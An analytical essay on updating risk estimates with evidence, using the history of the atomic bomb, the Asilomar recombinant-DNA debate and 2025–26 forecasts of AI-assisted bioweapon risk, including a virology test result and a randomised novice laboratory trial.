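The calculation also made governments more likely to try. In 1939 Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought that nobody could make a bomb, and British research was close to ending. When the calculation reached Tizard, he had a committee set up to investigate (Reed 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). The committee's report in the summer of 1941 then strongly influenced the American programme. The estimated chance of a bomb should have risen both because it needed less material than expected and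 because more people would now try to build it.

### The German judgement

German physicists had the same published papers. The German Army took over their uranium research in September 1939 and gave it up in 1942, after deciding it would not produce a weapon in time for the war. Popp and colleagues agree with that judgement for a uranium bomb. Electricity for a single American uranium separation plant cost about as much as the entire German nuclear programme. Popp and colleagues think Germany would have had a slim chance of making a few bombs from plutonium, a metal that reactors produce from uranium-238, but only if it had started a large project by about mid-1940.

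Historians still argue about what Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, had calculated. After Germany's defeat, the British held ten German scientists at a house called Farm Hall and secretly recorded them. On 6 August 1945, the day of Hiroshima, Heisenberg told Hahn that a bomb would need tonnes of uranium-235. He reasoned that 80 doublings would split about as many nuclei as a kilogram contains, and that a neutron taking 80 random steps of 6 centimetres typically ends up about √80 × 6 = 54 centimetres from its start. A uranium sphere of that radius weighs more than 12 tonnes. This estimate was too large because a bomb only has to produce neutrons faster than it loses them, not hold them through all 80 steps. Eight days later, he gave a lecture using the right method and calculated a radius of 6.2 centimetres.

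Rose (1999), in *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, takes the "tonnes" as proof that Heisenberg had misunderstood the critical mass. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, reply that Rose misread Heisenberg's wartime report on reactors, and that the random steps were a simplified explanation for Hahn, a chemist. Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, concludes from the recordings that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate the critical mass and so had not worked on a bomb. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, thinks that Heisenberg held back from a precise calculation and was relieved not to have to build the weapon.

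Heisenberg had most likely never done the calculation properly. If he had, he probably would not have told Hahn "tonnes", even as a simplification. He clearly could have solved the problem earlier, since he was able to solve it in a week. The recordings don't show whether he had failed to do so out of conscience, caution or lack of interest.

A German Army report of February 1942 put the critical mass at probably 10 to 100 kilograms, a range that includes the true value. This estimate was better than Frisch and Peierls's, but they had explained much better why the bomb would work. Popp and colleagues found no work in the German report on how an explosive would function, and nothing on splitting uranium-235 with fast neutrons.

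The German judgement was about whether Germany could build a bomb during the war, so it was poor evidence about whether a richer country beyond the reach of bombers could build one. Heisenberg seems to have missed this difference, and at first he did not believe that the Hiroshima bomb was atomic.

### Silence as evidence

Szilard's first attempt at secrecy failed. The Columbia physicists agreed in March 1939 to delay their papers on neutrons, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published, and the Columbia group then did the same. On 22 April, Joliot's team published its figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within a week, two chemists in Hamburg had written to the German War Office about a possible explosive, and a British minister had asked officials to secure Belgian uranium.

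Newspapers covered fission eagerly throughout 1939, and the New York Times called it the year's greatest discovery. By mid-1940 American physicists were withholding their results, and papers on fission stopped appearing in their journals. Someone who judged the risk by how much people discussed fission would have become less worried just as the bomb became more likely.

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, drew the opposite conclusion. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, but hardly anyone abroad responded. According to Scientific Russia, a Russian science website, he came across recent foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union should resume research and build a bomb.

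Suppose a Soviet physicist had put the chance of a serious American bomb programme at 25% before noticing the silence. The chance of silence might be 90% with such a programme and 30% without one, since many physicists had left for other war work and Time magazine reported that American science journals were shrinking. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the odds from 1/3 to 1 and the probability from 25% to 50%. That would justify an urgent letter to Stalin, even though the programme's existence would remain uncertain.

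If silence raises the estimate, continued publication must lower it. With the same figures, it would have cut the probability from 25% to about 5%. Peierls used this kind of reasoning when he studied German journals in the first years of the war and concluded, correctly, that Germany had no crash programme. Popp and colleagues count some 500 German papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. In 1944 Oppenheimer warned that one such paper might be a deliberate deception. His concern was reasonable, but hundreds of papers would have been much harder to fake.

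A lack of new papers can also mean that people have given up. Papers on building with diamond nearly stopped after 2013 because hardly anyone was still working on it. Fission papers, by contrast, dwindled in the middle of a war, months after fission had been the most exciting subject in physics. Checking what has happened to the authors also helps to distinguish the two cases. If they have lost their funding or moved openly to another subject, the work has probably stopped, but if they all still have jobs and none are publishing, it has probably become secret.

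### How far an outsider should have moved

The table gives rough estimates of how likely a nuclear bomb explosion by 1950 would have seemed to a careful observer who knew the physics. Which of the last two rows applies depends on whether the observer had seen the 1940 calculation, which very few people had.

| Date | Evidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Rutherford's remark | 2% | 2% |
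| January 1939 | The discovery of fission | 2% | 10% |
| March–April 1939 | Enough neutrons for a chain reaction | 10% | 20% |
| Late April 1939 | A bomb would need rare uranium-235 | 20% | 16% |
| March 1940 | The Frisch–Peierls calculation, for its readers | 16% | 40% |
| 1942 | The silence of American journals, for everyone else | 16% | 28% |

Rutherford's remark should not have changed estimates of the risk of an atomic bomb, because physicists already knew how inefficient the existing methods were. The discovery of fission should have caused the largest proportional increase, since it was close to the discovery that Szilard and Landau had said to watch for. The need for uranium-235 should have lowered the estimates only modestly, because it made a bomb expensive but not impossible.

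The 40% estimate for readers of the 1940 calculation allows for its guessed cross-section. A reader might have given a 60% chance that the critical mass was below 100 kilograms and, if it was, a two-in-three chance that some government would produce enough uranium-235 by 1950, given the war. The 28% estimate assumes a 50% chance of a bomb by 1950 if the United States had a serious programme and a 5% chance if it did not. The silence doubled the probability an outsider would give to such a programme, which closed about half the gap between the outsider's estimate of a bomb by 1950 and the reader's.

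A skilled outsider could have done better. Peierls's formula and Bohr's argument about uranium-235 were both in print by October 1939, and Frisch and Peierls needed only a few days to combine them. Trying a range of cross-sections would have given critical masses from under a kilogram to several tonnes. That range was too wide to show that a bomb was practical, but it would have shown that nobody could yet rule one out and that the estimate depended heavily on the cross-section, which a laboratory could measure.

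## Recombinant DNA from 1974 to 1982: fast progress and falling fear

Gene splicing, like fission, went from a surprising laboratory result to widespread use within about ten years. Each step toward a fission bomb gave people more reason to fear one, but fear of gene splicing fell as the technique spread. In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments in case the experiments started epidemics or spread cancer. By 1982 the US government had dropped most of the rules that followed.

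### Sticky ends and gut bacteria

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, discovered that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces with these ends will join. A biologist can use the enzyme to insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene as it multiplies, and may also make the substance that the gene encodes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the idea of making human hormones this way to a Stanford student's research proposal of 1969.

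The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In 1971 Mertz planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into it. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, feared that the bacteria might cause cancer in people, as Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* Pollack called Berg, who postponed the experiment.

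Some reassuring evidence about SV40 already existed, because the virus had contaminated early polio vaccine. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that experts who met in January 1973 saw no sign of a change in cancer rates among several million people who had received the vaccine. But a single dose of virus is different from a gut bacterium that might keep producing viral DNA for years.

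*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists other fears of the time, including drug-resistant microbes, new plant diseases and gut bacteria that could digest cellulose. Nature produces many harmless organisms and very few extremely dangerous ones, but a new way of making organisms might not follow the same pattern. However, the mutants scientists had already made in laboratories were unusually feeble.

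### From moratorium to guidelines

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Grace found that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium.

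About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to end the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched four levels of precaution to four levels of estimated risk. At the low-risk level, workers could not pipette by mouth. At the highest, they entered through air locks and showered on leaving. Scientists were still supposed to put off a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

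The participants also backed *biological containment*, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They expected this to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", and thought later research might show that many of the hazards were less serious or less likely than they suspected.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the Asilomar rules on an interim basis the next day. Full guidelines followed in July 1976. According to LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the guidelines lacked a clear process for revision. People expected the rules to change as evidence came in, but nobody had said in advance which results would justify relaxing them. This made it harder to tell later whether evidence had caused the changes.

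### Weak bacteria and the Falmouth meeting

Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama produced the first approved weakened strain, χ1776, in 1976. It needed nutrients that are scarce outside a laboratory, and bile killed it. The approach was sound, but the early safety estimates were too optimistic. Disabled strains survived at higher levels than predicted when Stuart Levy tested them in people.

Nearly everyone used a weak laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which had come from a patient in the 1920s and had grown in laboratories ever since. In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether added DNA could turn K-12 into the cause of an epidemic. To cause one, a germ must survive the stomach, compete with other gut bacteria, harm its host and spread to other people. One inserted gene was very unlikely to supply all of these abilities. Researchers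 had also tried to make K-12 cause disease by adding genes known to make other strains harmful, and had failed. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to NIH that the participants agreed that inserted DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ.

Much of this reasoning was two years old. Fredrickson notes that one of the Asilomar working groups had made similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Two British bacteriologists had also presented evidence there that K-12 seldom passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. One of them, Ephraim Anderson, asked that working group to raise their hands if they had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience. Part of the fall in fear in 1977 therefore came from asking the right specialists about facts they already knew, so a careful estimate in 1975 would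 have been lower.

The Falmouth meeting was much less reassuring about whether spliced genes could move from K-12 into the hardier *E. coli* strains that already live in people. A gene that reached one of those strains could persist even if the K-12 died.

### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the fear of tumour viruses directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and causes tumours in young rodents. They planned to put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, give the bacteria to mice, and check the animals' blood for antibodies, which would indicate infection. If bacteria could deliver a tumour virus to an animal, this experiment had a good chance of detecting it.

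The experimenters first needed to know what the viral DNA could do without bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the virus itself. Injecting a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a microgram was still enough to cause an infection. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, stayed healthy. This result was reassuring in itself, since people would most likely swallow escaped gut bacteria.

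The results for spliced DNA appeared in *Science* in March 1979. Living bacteria that carried one copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid did not infect mice, whether eaten or injected. But purified DNA with two copies joined end to end did infect mice when injected, as did bacterial viruses that carried the double copy. A mouse cell can cut one complete ring of viral DNA out of the double copy and start making virus.

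Supporters of looser rules emphasised that the bacteria had been harmless and that splicing had made the tumour virus far less infectious. Critics writing in *Nature* that December drew the opposite lesson from the double copies, which had given viral DNA a new way into an animal. Both descriptions were accurate. The living bacteria mattered more than the injections for the chance of an epidemic, because bacteria can spread between people, unlike purified DNA. The experiments were good evidence against the scenario that had worried Pollack, although they covered only one virus in one kind of animal.

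They also came late. The rules required a maximum-containment laboratory for this work, and Fredrickson later wrote that the Asilomar restrictions had "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out the real risks.

Scientists also pointed out that by 1978 they had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and harmed nobody. This was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each study had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a visible accident, the chance of seeing none in 250 would still have been 78%. The record was almost no evidence against a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per study.

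### A falling estimate during an acceleration

By 1980 gene splicing was routine, so the probability of its arrival had reached 100%. The table gives rough guesses of how a cautious observer might have revised the danger given arrival, which here means the chance that an accident kills at least a million people by 2000.

| Route to disaster | Danger in 1974 | Danger in 1980 | Main reason for the change |
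|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory strain causes an epidemic | 1% | 0.1% | Falmouth |
| Spliced genes spread through wild bacteria | 0.5% | 0.3% | Weakened strains, rare transfer of plasmids |
| Tumour-virus DNA in bacteria spreads cancer | 0.5% | 0.1% | The polyoma experiments |
| Total | 2% | 0.5% | |

Suppose the observer in 1974 gave the technique an 80% chance of becoming routine, with the other 20% allowing for a lasting ban. The risk was then 80% × 2% = 1.6%. In 1980 it was 100% × 0.5% = 0.5%. The risk fell by more than two-thirds even though the probability of arrival rose by a quarter.

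Fear could fall during fast progress because gene splicing made its own danger easier to study. Biologists could choose a weaker host and test a feared bacterium on mice before thousands of laboratories grew it. Physicists could not make an atomic bomb safer by learning more about it, because its purpose is to destroy.

### Evidence or interest?

Most of the scientists involved said they had become less worried because the evidence was reassuring. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues instead that social interests, especially those of governments, companies and scientists, settled the matter and that the technical problems remained unresolved. Yi describes critics who thought Asilomar had treated a broad social question as a narrow technical one. They included the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who served on NIH's advisory committee as a lay member.

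If evidence drove the changes, the rules should have been relaxed after the reassuring results came in, but if interests drove them, the rules should have been relaxed after the money and political pressure arrived.

| Date | Evidence | Commercial and political events | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | K-12 seldom passes on plasmids | Stanford applies for a patent on gene splicing | Moratorium, then the Asilomar limits |
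| 1976 | First approved weakened strain | Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founds Genentech | Strict guidelines |
| 1977 | Falmouth | Congress considers bills to regulate the research | Little change |
| 1978 | A workshop on the risks of viral DNA | Drug companies meet government officials | Major relaxation in December |
| 1979 | Polyoma results in March | More meetings with drug companies | Committee votes in September to exempt most K-12 work |
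| 1980–82 | More years without an accident | The Supreme Court allows patents on living organisms | K-12 exemption, then mostly local oversight |

NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978, eighteen months after Falmouth, exempting some experiments and lowering precautions for many others. This timing fits the scientists' account. The polyoma results appeared in print three months later, so the published results cannot have caused the change, though NIH may have known some of them earlier. The published results could have influenced the K-12 exemption.

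Commercial interest alone does not explain the early timeline well. Stanford filed its patent application before the Asilomar participants chose strict limits, and NIH issued its toughest guidelines the year Genentech began. But the industry was tiny then, and its influence grew later. By November 1976, drug companies were asking for changes to the rules.

Professional interests fit the events of 1977 better. Many biologists feared that Congress would create a permanent regulator for their work. Gorbach sent his letter on 14 July, and ten days later the *New York Times* ran the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare After All". The full proceedings of the Falmouth meeting did not appear until 1978, so politicians and the public heard the reassuring conclusion about K-12 months before outsiders could read the details, including the open questions about wild bacteria. In October one of the scientists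 who had raised the alarm in 1974 wrote a letter opposing a House bill, citing the new assessment of K-12 and the harm the bill would do to research.

Some people changed their minds before there was much new evidence. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter, then called for an end to the moratorium at Asilomar seven months later. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed. No experiment in those seven months explains the reversal, though Watson may have decided that his original fear was a mistake.

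Britain offers a rough comparison with the United States, which Wright draws in *Molecular Politics*. From 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy, even though scientists in both countries could read the same papers. The British advisory committee included trade union representatives for laboratory workers, and who sat on the committee evidently mattered. After 1978 the two policies grew similar again. This fits Wright's account of worries about international competition, but it would also have happened if reassuring evidence had persuaded both committees.

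The later steps in loosening the rules depended least on experiments. Falmouth and the polyoma work dealt with *E. coli*, mostly K-12, and gave little information about other organisms, yet the rules for those organisms loosened too. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers proposed making the guidelines voluntary. That may have been sensible policy, because a government can reasonably accept the same small risk with fewer precautions as the benefits of a technology grow. But it means that the date of a rule change is a poor guide to when the danger fell.

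The evidence justified most of the fall in fear of an accident with K-12. The interests of those involved better explain why the good news spread so quickly, why the harder question about wild bacteria received less attention, and why relaxation went beyond what the experiments had covered.

### What the reassurance left out

The Asilomar organisers excluded two subjects from the meeting, the genetic engineering of people and the military use of gene splicing. Scientists at the Falmouth meeting considered whether a harmless strain could become dangerous by accident. The finding that K-12 rarely survives in the gut gives no reassurance about deliberate attacks, because a weapons laboratory would start with a dangerous germ and could choose one that survives there.

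From the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union's secret Biopreparat programme used genetic methods to try to make germs resistant to antibiotics. This aim was close to that of one of the experiments the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer.

Suppose the observer in the earlier table also thought that, if gene splicing became routine, there was a 1% chance of deliberate misuse killing a million people by 2000, and had no reason to change that estimate. The total risk would then have been 80% × 3% = 2.4% in 1974 and 100% × 1.5% = 1.5% in 1980. Although the total fell, the part due to misuse rose from 0.8% to 1%, or from a third of the total to two-thirds. An observer who heard only that scientists were no longer worried would have missed this increase.

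No such attack happened. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, told Grace that natural organisms still made more promising weapons than artificial ones. He said this before AI systems could help to design biological agents.

Most participants and many historians have judged the caution of 1975 reasonable given what people knew, and Walters estimated that it delayed research by two or three years at most. Pollack and Cobb credit the debate with measures that made the technology safe to use. Yi, in a less admiring anniversary history, describes a race to clone the insulin gene in which a University of California team broke the new rules, and quotes an Asilomar participant who regretted that the meeting had done "little or nothing" about the influence of big business on universities. When scientists returned to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary conference in February 2025, they put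 biological weapons on the programme.

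## AI and bioweapons: risk forecasts made before and after the evidence

By 2025, AI models could answer hard questions about laboratory work with viruses. Some experts feared that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. Forecasters estimated this risk before and after two surprises. In April 2025, a model matched a team of leading virologists on a test, years sooner than most forecasters had expected. That summer, a laboratory trial found that AI helped beginners much less than forecasters had expected.

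Some of the forecasters had also made *conditional forecasts*, which state in advance what the risk will be if a named event occurs. If the event occurs, anyone can compare the new estimate with the conditional forecast. This check is especially useful for biological attacks because there are few past cases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that people who assess cyber risks can consult records of real attacks, while those who assess biological risks must reason about attacks that have not happened.

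### The first survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%.

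Participants then estimated the same risk under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. One assumption was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% in that case, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

In a separate scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts might have given a different figure for the same safeguards in the test scenario.

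The experts' median risk estimate was slightly higher for AI that does well on a test than for AI that enables half of all non-experts to make a virus, even though the second seems much more dangerous. The difference is too small to mean much, but the closeness of the two estimates suggests that many experts treated a high score as nearly equivalent to the real ability.

### What the figures imply about timing

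The overall risk is an average over futures with and without the capability. If p is the chance that AI would match the virologists by early 2026, then:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × risk without the capability

The last term can't be negative, so p can be at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 20%, and it is that high only if there is no risk without the capability. If the risk without it was 0.2%, p was about 8%. A low p fits the participants' other answers, since most of them did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030.

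The 20% limit applies to one person with consistent beliefs. It need not apply to medians, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Here are three invented experts, all of whom are consistent:

| | Chance of the capability | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Second expert | 90% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
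| Third expert | 50% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would think the group had made a mistake, because 50% × 1.5% is already 0.75%. A published median can hide the views of both the first expert, who thinks the capability is dangerous but very unlikely, and the second, who thinks it is very likely but harmless.

### What the test result should have done

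Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists in April 2025. A participant who kept to the conditional forecast should then have raised the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Dividing the new odds by the old gives the likelihood ratio:

(1.5 ÷ 98.5) ÷ (0.3 ÷ 99.7) ≈ 5.1

The median answers implied that an early high score was about five times as likely in futures with a large epidemic in 2028 as in futures without one. AI would not have to cause all of the extra epidemics, because an early high score might also be a sign that biological technology in general was advancing faster than expected.

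### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The danger depends on what people can do with a model's help, which a test of the model's knowledge doesn't measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial at Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's abilities in biology. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete basic tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The tasks used a harmless virus that cannot copy itself unaided.

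Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had access to the internet and the leading AI models, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

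The trial was less informative than hoped because so few people succeeded. It was designed for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median predictions of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The 27% prediction was far too high. If each person in the AI group had had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million.

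But 27% is only 2.25 times 12%, and the trial could not rule out an effect that large, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Forecasters clearly misjudged how many beginners would succeed, but their estimate of how much AI multiplied a beginner's chances may not have been far off.

### How the forecasters revised

The later panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The virologists predicted the trial's results least accurately, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters most accurately, with 8% and 16%, though the groups were small.

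The panel also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Before the forecasters knew the trial's results, their median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

| News | Risk before | Risk after | Likelihood ratio |
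|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on a test (first panel, conditional forecast) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.1 |
| The trial's results (second panel) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| The trial's results (the 15 who had predicted them best) | 0.18% | 0.10% | 0.56 |

The ratio of 0.67 describes the change in the median, and few individual forecasters may have applied it. The 30 people who did not change their estimates in effect assigned the trial a ratio of 1. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers, which probably explains some of the changes. For example, someone whose estimate was 0.005% might have raised it after seeing that the others were much higher.

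Lowering the risk estimate by a third seems like a lot. Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the trial provides almost no evidence about accidents, government programmes or attackers with scientific training. If AI-assisted beginners accounted for a third of the original 0.3%, their share would have to fall to zero to bring the estimate down to 0.2%. A small trial of 2025 models cannot justify that for 2028. The revision makes more sense for people who had expected many more beginners to succeed without AI than did, since the trial gave them a second reason to lower their estimates.

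Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, wrote for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the trial had led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. Righetti also warned that such trials may underestimate what models can do in other settings, because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well.

### Why the later panel started at 0.3%

The second panel's first estimate of 0.3% is surprisingly low, because o3 had already met the condition under which the first panel forecast a risk of 1.5%. A forecaster who started from 1.5% and multiplied it by 0.67, the ratio of the second panel's final estimate to its first, would have ended at 1.0% rather than the panel's 0.2%.

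The second panel was a different group of people, who may have been less worried to begin with and would perhaps have said 0.1% even before o3. This is hard to rule out because no published survey has answers from the same people before and after the test result. However, the difference between the panels would have to explain a large gap, since three-quarters of the second panel put the risk at 1% or less.

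The second survey also used a broader definition, counting outbreaks that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Adding the damage criterion can only make the event more probable, so it can't explain a lower estimate.

Safeguards may explain part of the gap. AI companies had begun adding filters that block dangerous biological questions. The first panel had expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk, but it had also assumed a law on DNA orders. *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that as late as June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for stronger protection against AI-assisted bioweapons.

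The most likely explanation is that forecasters had stopped treating the test as a good measure of danger. The two panels largely agreed on the risk if people could actually do the lab work. The first put it at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza, and the second put it at 1.3% if half of the trial's participants completed the core tasks, although influenza is harder to make than the trial's virus. The panels differed in how they responded to the test score. A hypothetical score raised the first panel's estimate fivefold, but the actual score had no visible effect on the second panel's estimate.

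Forecasters could reasonably have discounted the test if they had learned something that justified it. Returning from 1.5% to 0.3% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about one-fifth. A few months without an attack is far weaker evidence than that, because everyone expected no attack in 2025, whether or not one would come in 2028. Before the trial, there was little direct evidence that high-scoring models failed to help people in laboratories. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had warned that studies of the subject were immature and often speculative, but the experts in the first survey could have known that too.

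Some forecasters may therefore have failed to follow a conditional forecast they would have endorsed a year earlier. In Joe Carlsmith's example, a "scary smart" AI seems less frightening as a distant possibility than when it arrives. The opposite may have happened with o3. People asked to imagine AI that could beat virologists may have pictured a world full of expert machines, then found that the actual model was a chatbot that still made mistakes.

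The experts' 1.5% estimate was probably too high when they gave it, since they rated a test score as at least as dangerous as widespread real ability. But anyone who gave that estimate and later reported 0.3% should have explained the change. Saying that the test turned out not to matter is a legitimate explanation only if they also say what showed them this and whether they will discount the next test too.

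### From test scores to laboratory skill

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists averaged 22% on test questions in their own specialties, while the leading AI model scored 44%. A model can score this well and still be of little use to a beginner. Experts wrote the questions, which therefore describe the problem clearly and in the right technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

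The trial's records support this. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Hong and colleagues could compare heavy and light users of AI on only one task, and the heavy users did no better. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. AI seems to have helped beginners more with computer-based work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on such tasks in biology as beginners with only the internet.

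One explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that comes from experience and is hard to put into words. If so, the barrier might last for years, because a beginner with a better chatbot would still lack that skill.

But much of the failure came from plans that could not have worked. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported a reanalysis of the trial's AI conversations and laboratory notebooks by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. In one task, participants had to make a plan on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) finished, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work, so the success rate was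 12 out of 29, or 41%.

The AI models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 had requested materials. If all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people, or 32% of the group, would have finished the task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 18% of the group without AI finished it. The 32% is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan in 2025 may also have been better at the practical work, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, good planning advice alone might have made AI considerably helpful on a task where it had appeared useless.

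This weakens the case for having lowered the risk estimate after the trial. If beginners failed for lack of practical skill, forecasters could expect the same protection in 2028, but if bad advice was part of the reason, they should expect less protection each time the advice improves. Companies released four new leading models during the trial.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reached more worrying conclusions in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. This is mainly evidence that AI helps with planning, and the trial had also found signs of that. But the institute added that in its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory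 tasks.

Beginners may also come to need less manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which AI-written instructions correctly directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. They conclude that AI's help is so far mostly digital, and they expect people with some biological training to benefit more than complete beginners. A trial of beginners can't measure how much AI helps a small team of trained biologists, who would be more dangerous even without AI. Righetti thinks trials with experts are essential but considerably harder to run.

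### Newer forecasts and the next trial

A conditional forecast is harder to explain away if the condition is close to the feared event. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the annual risk that a lone attacker or very small group would cause an epidemic. The estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if both a randomised trial shows that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and an expert panel judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Eleven reviewers gave lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure ran from 0.15% to 13%, so the estimate is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its exact size.

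Active Site's trial did not meet the first condition. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's, on tasks easier than making influenza. Someone using Righetti's forecast would therefore not have had reason to raise the estimate when o3 did well on a test. A clear reason to raise it would be a later trial that found a large effect, provided AI also met the second condition.

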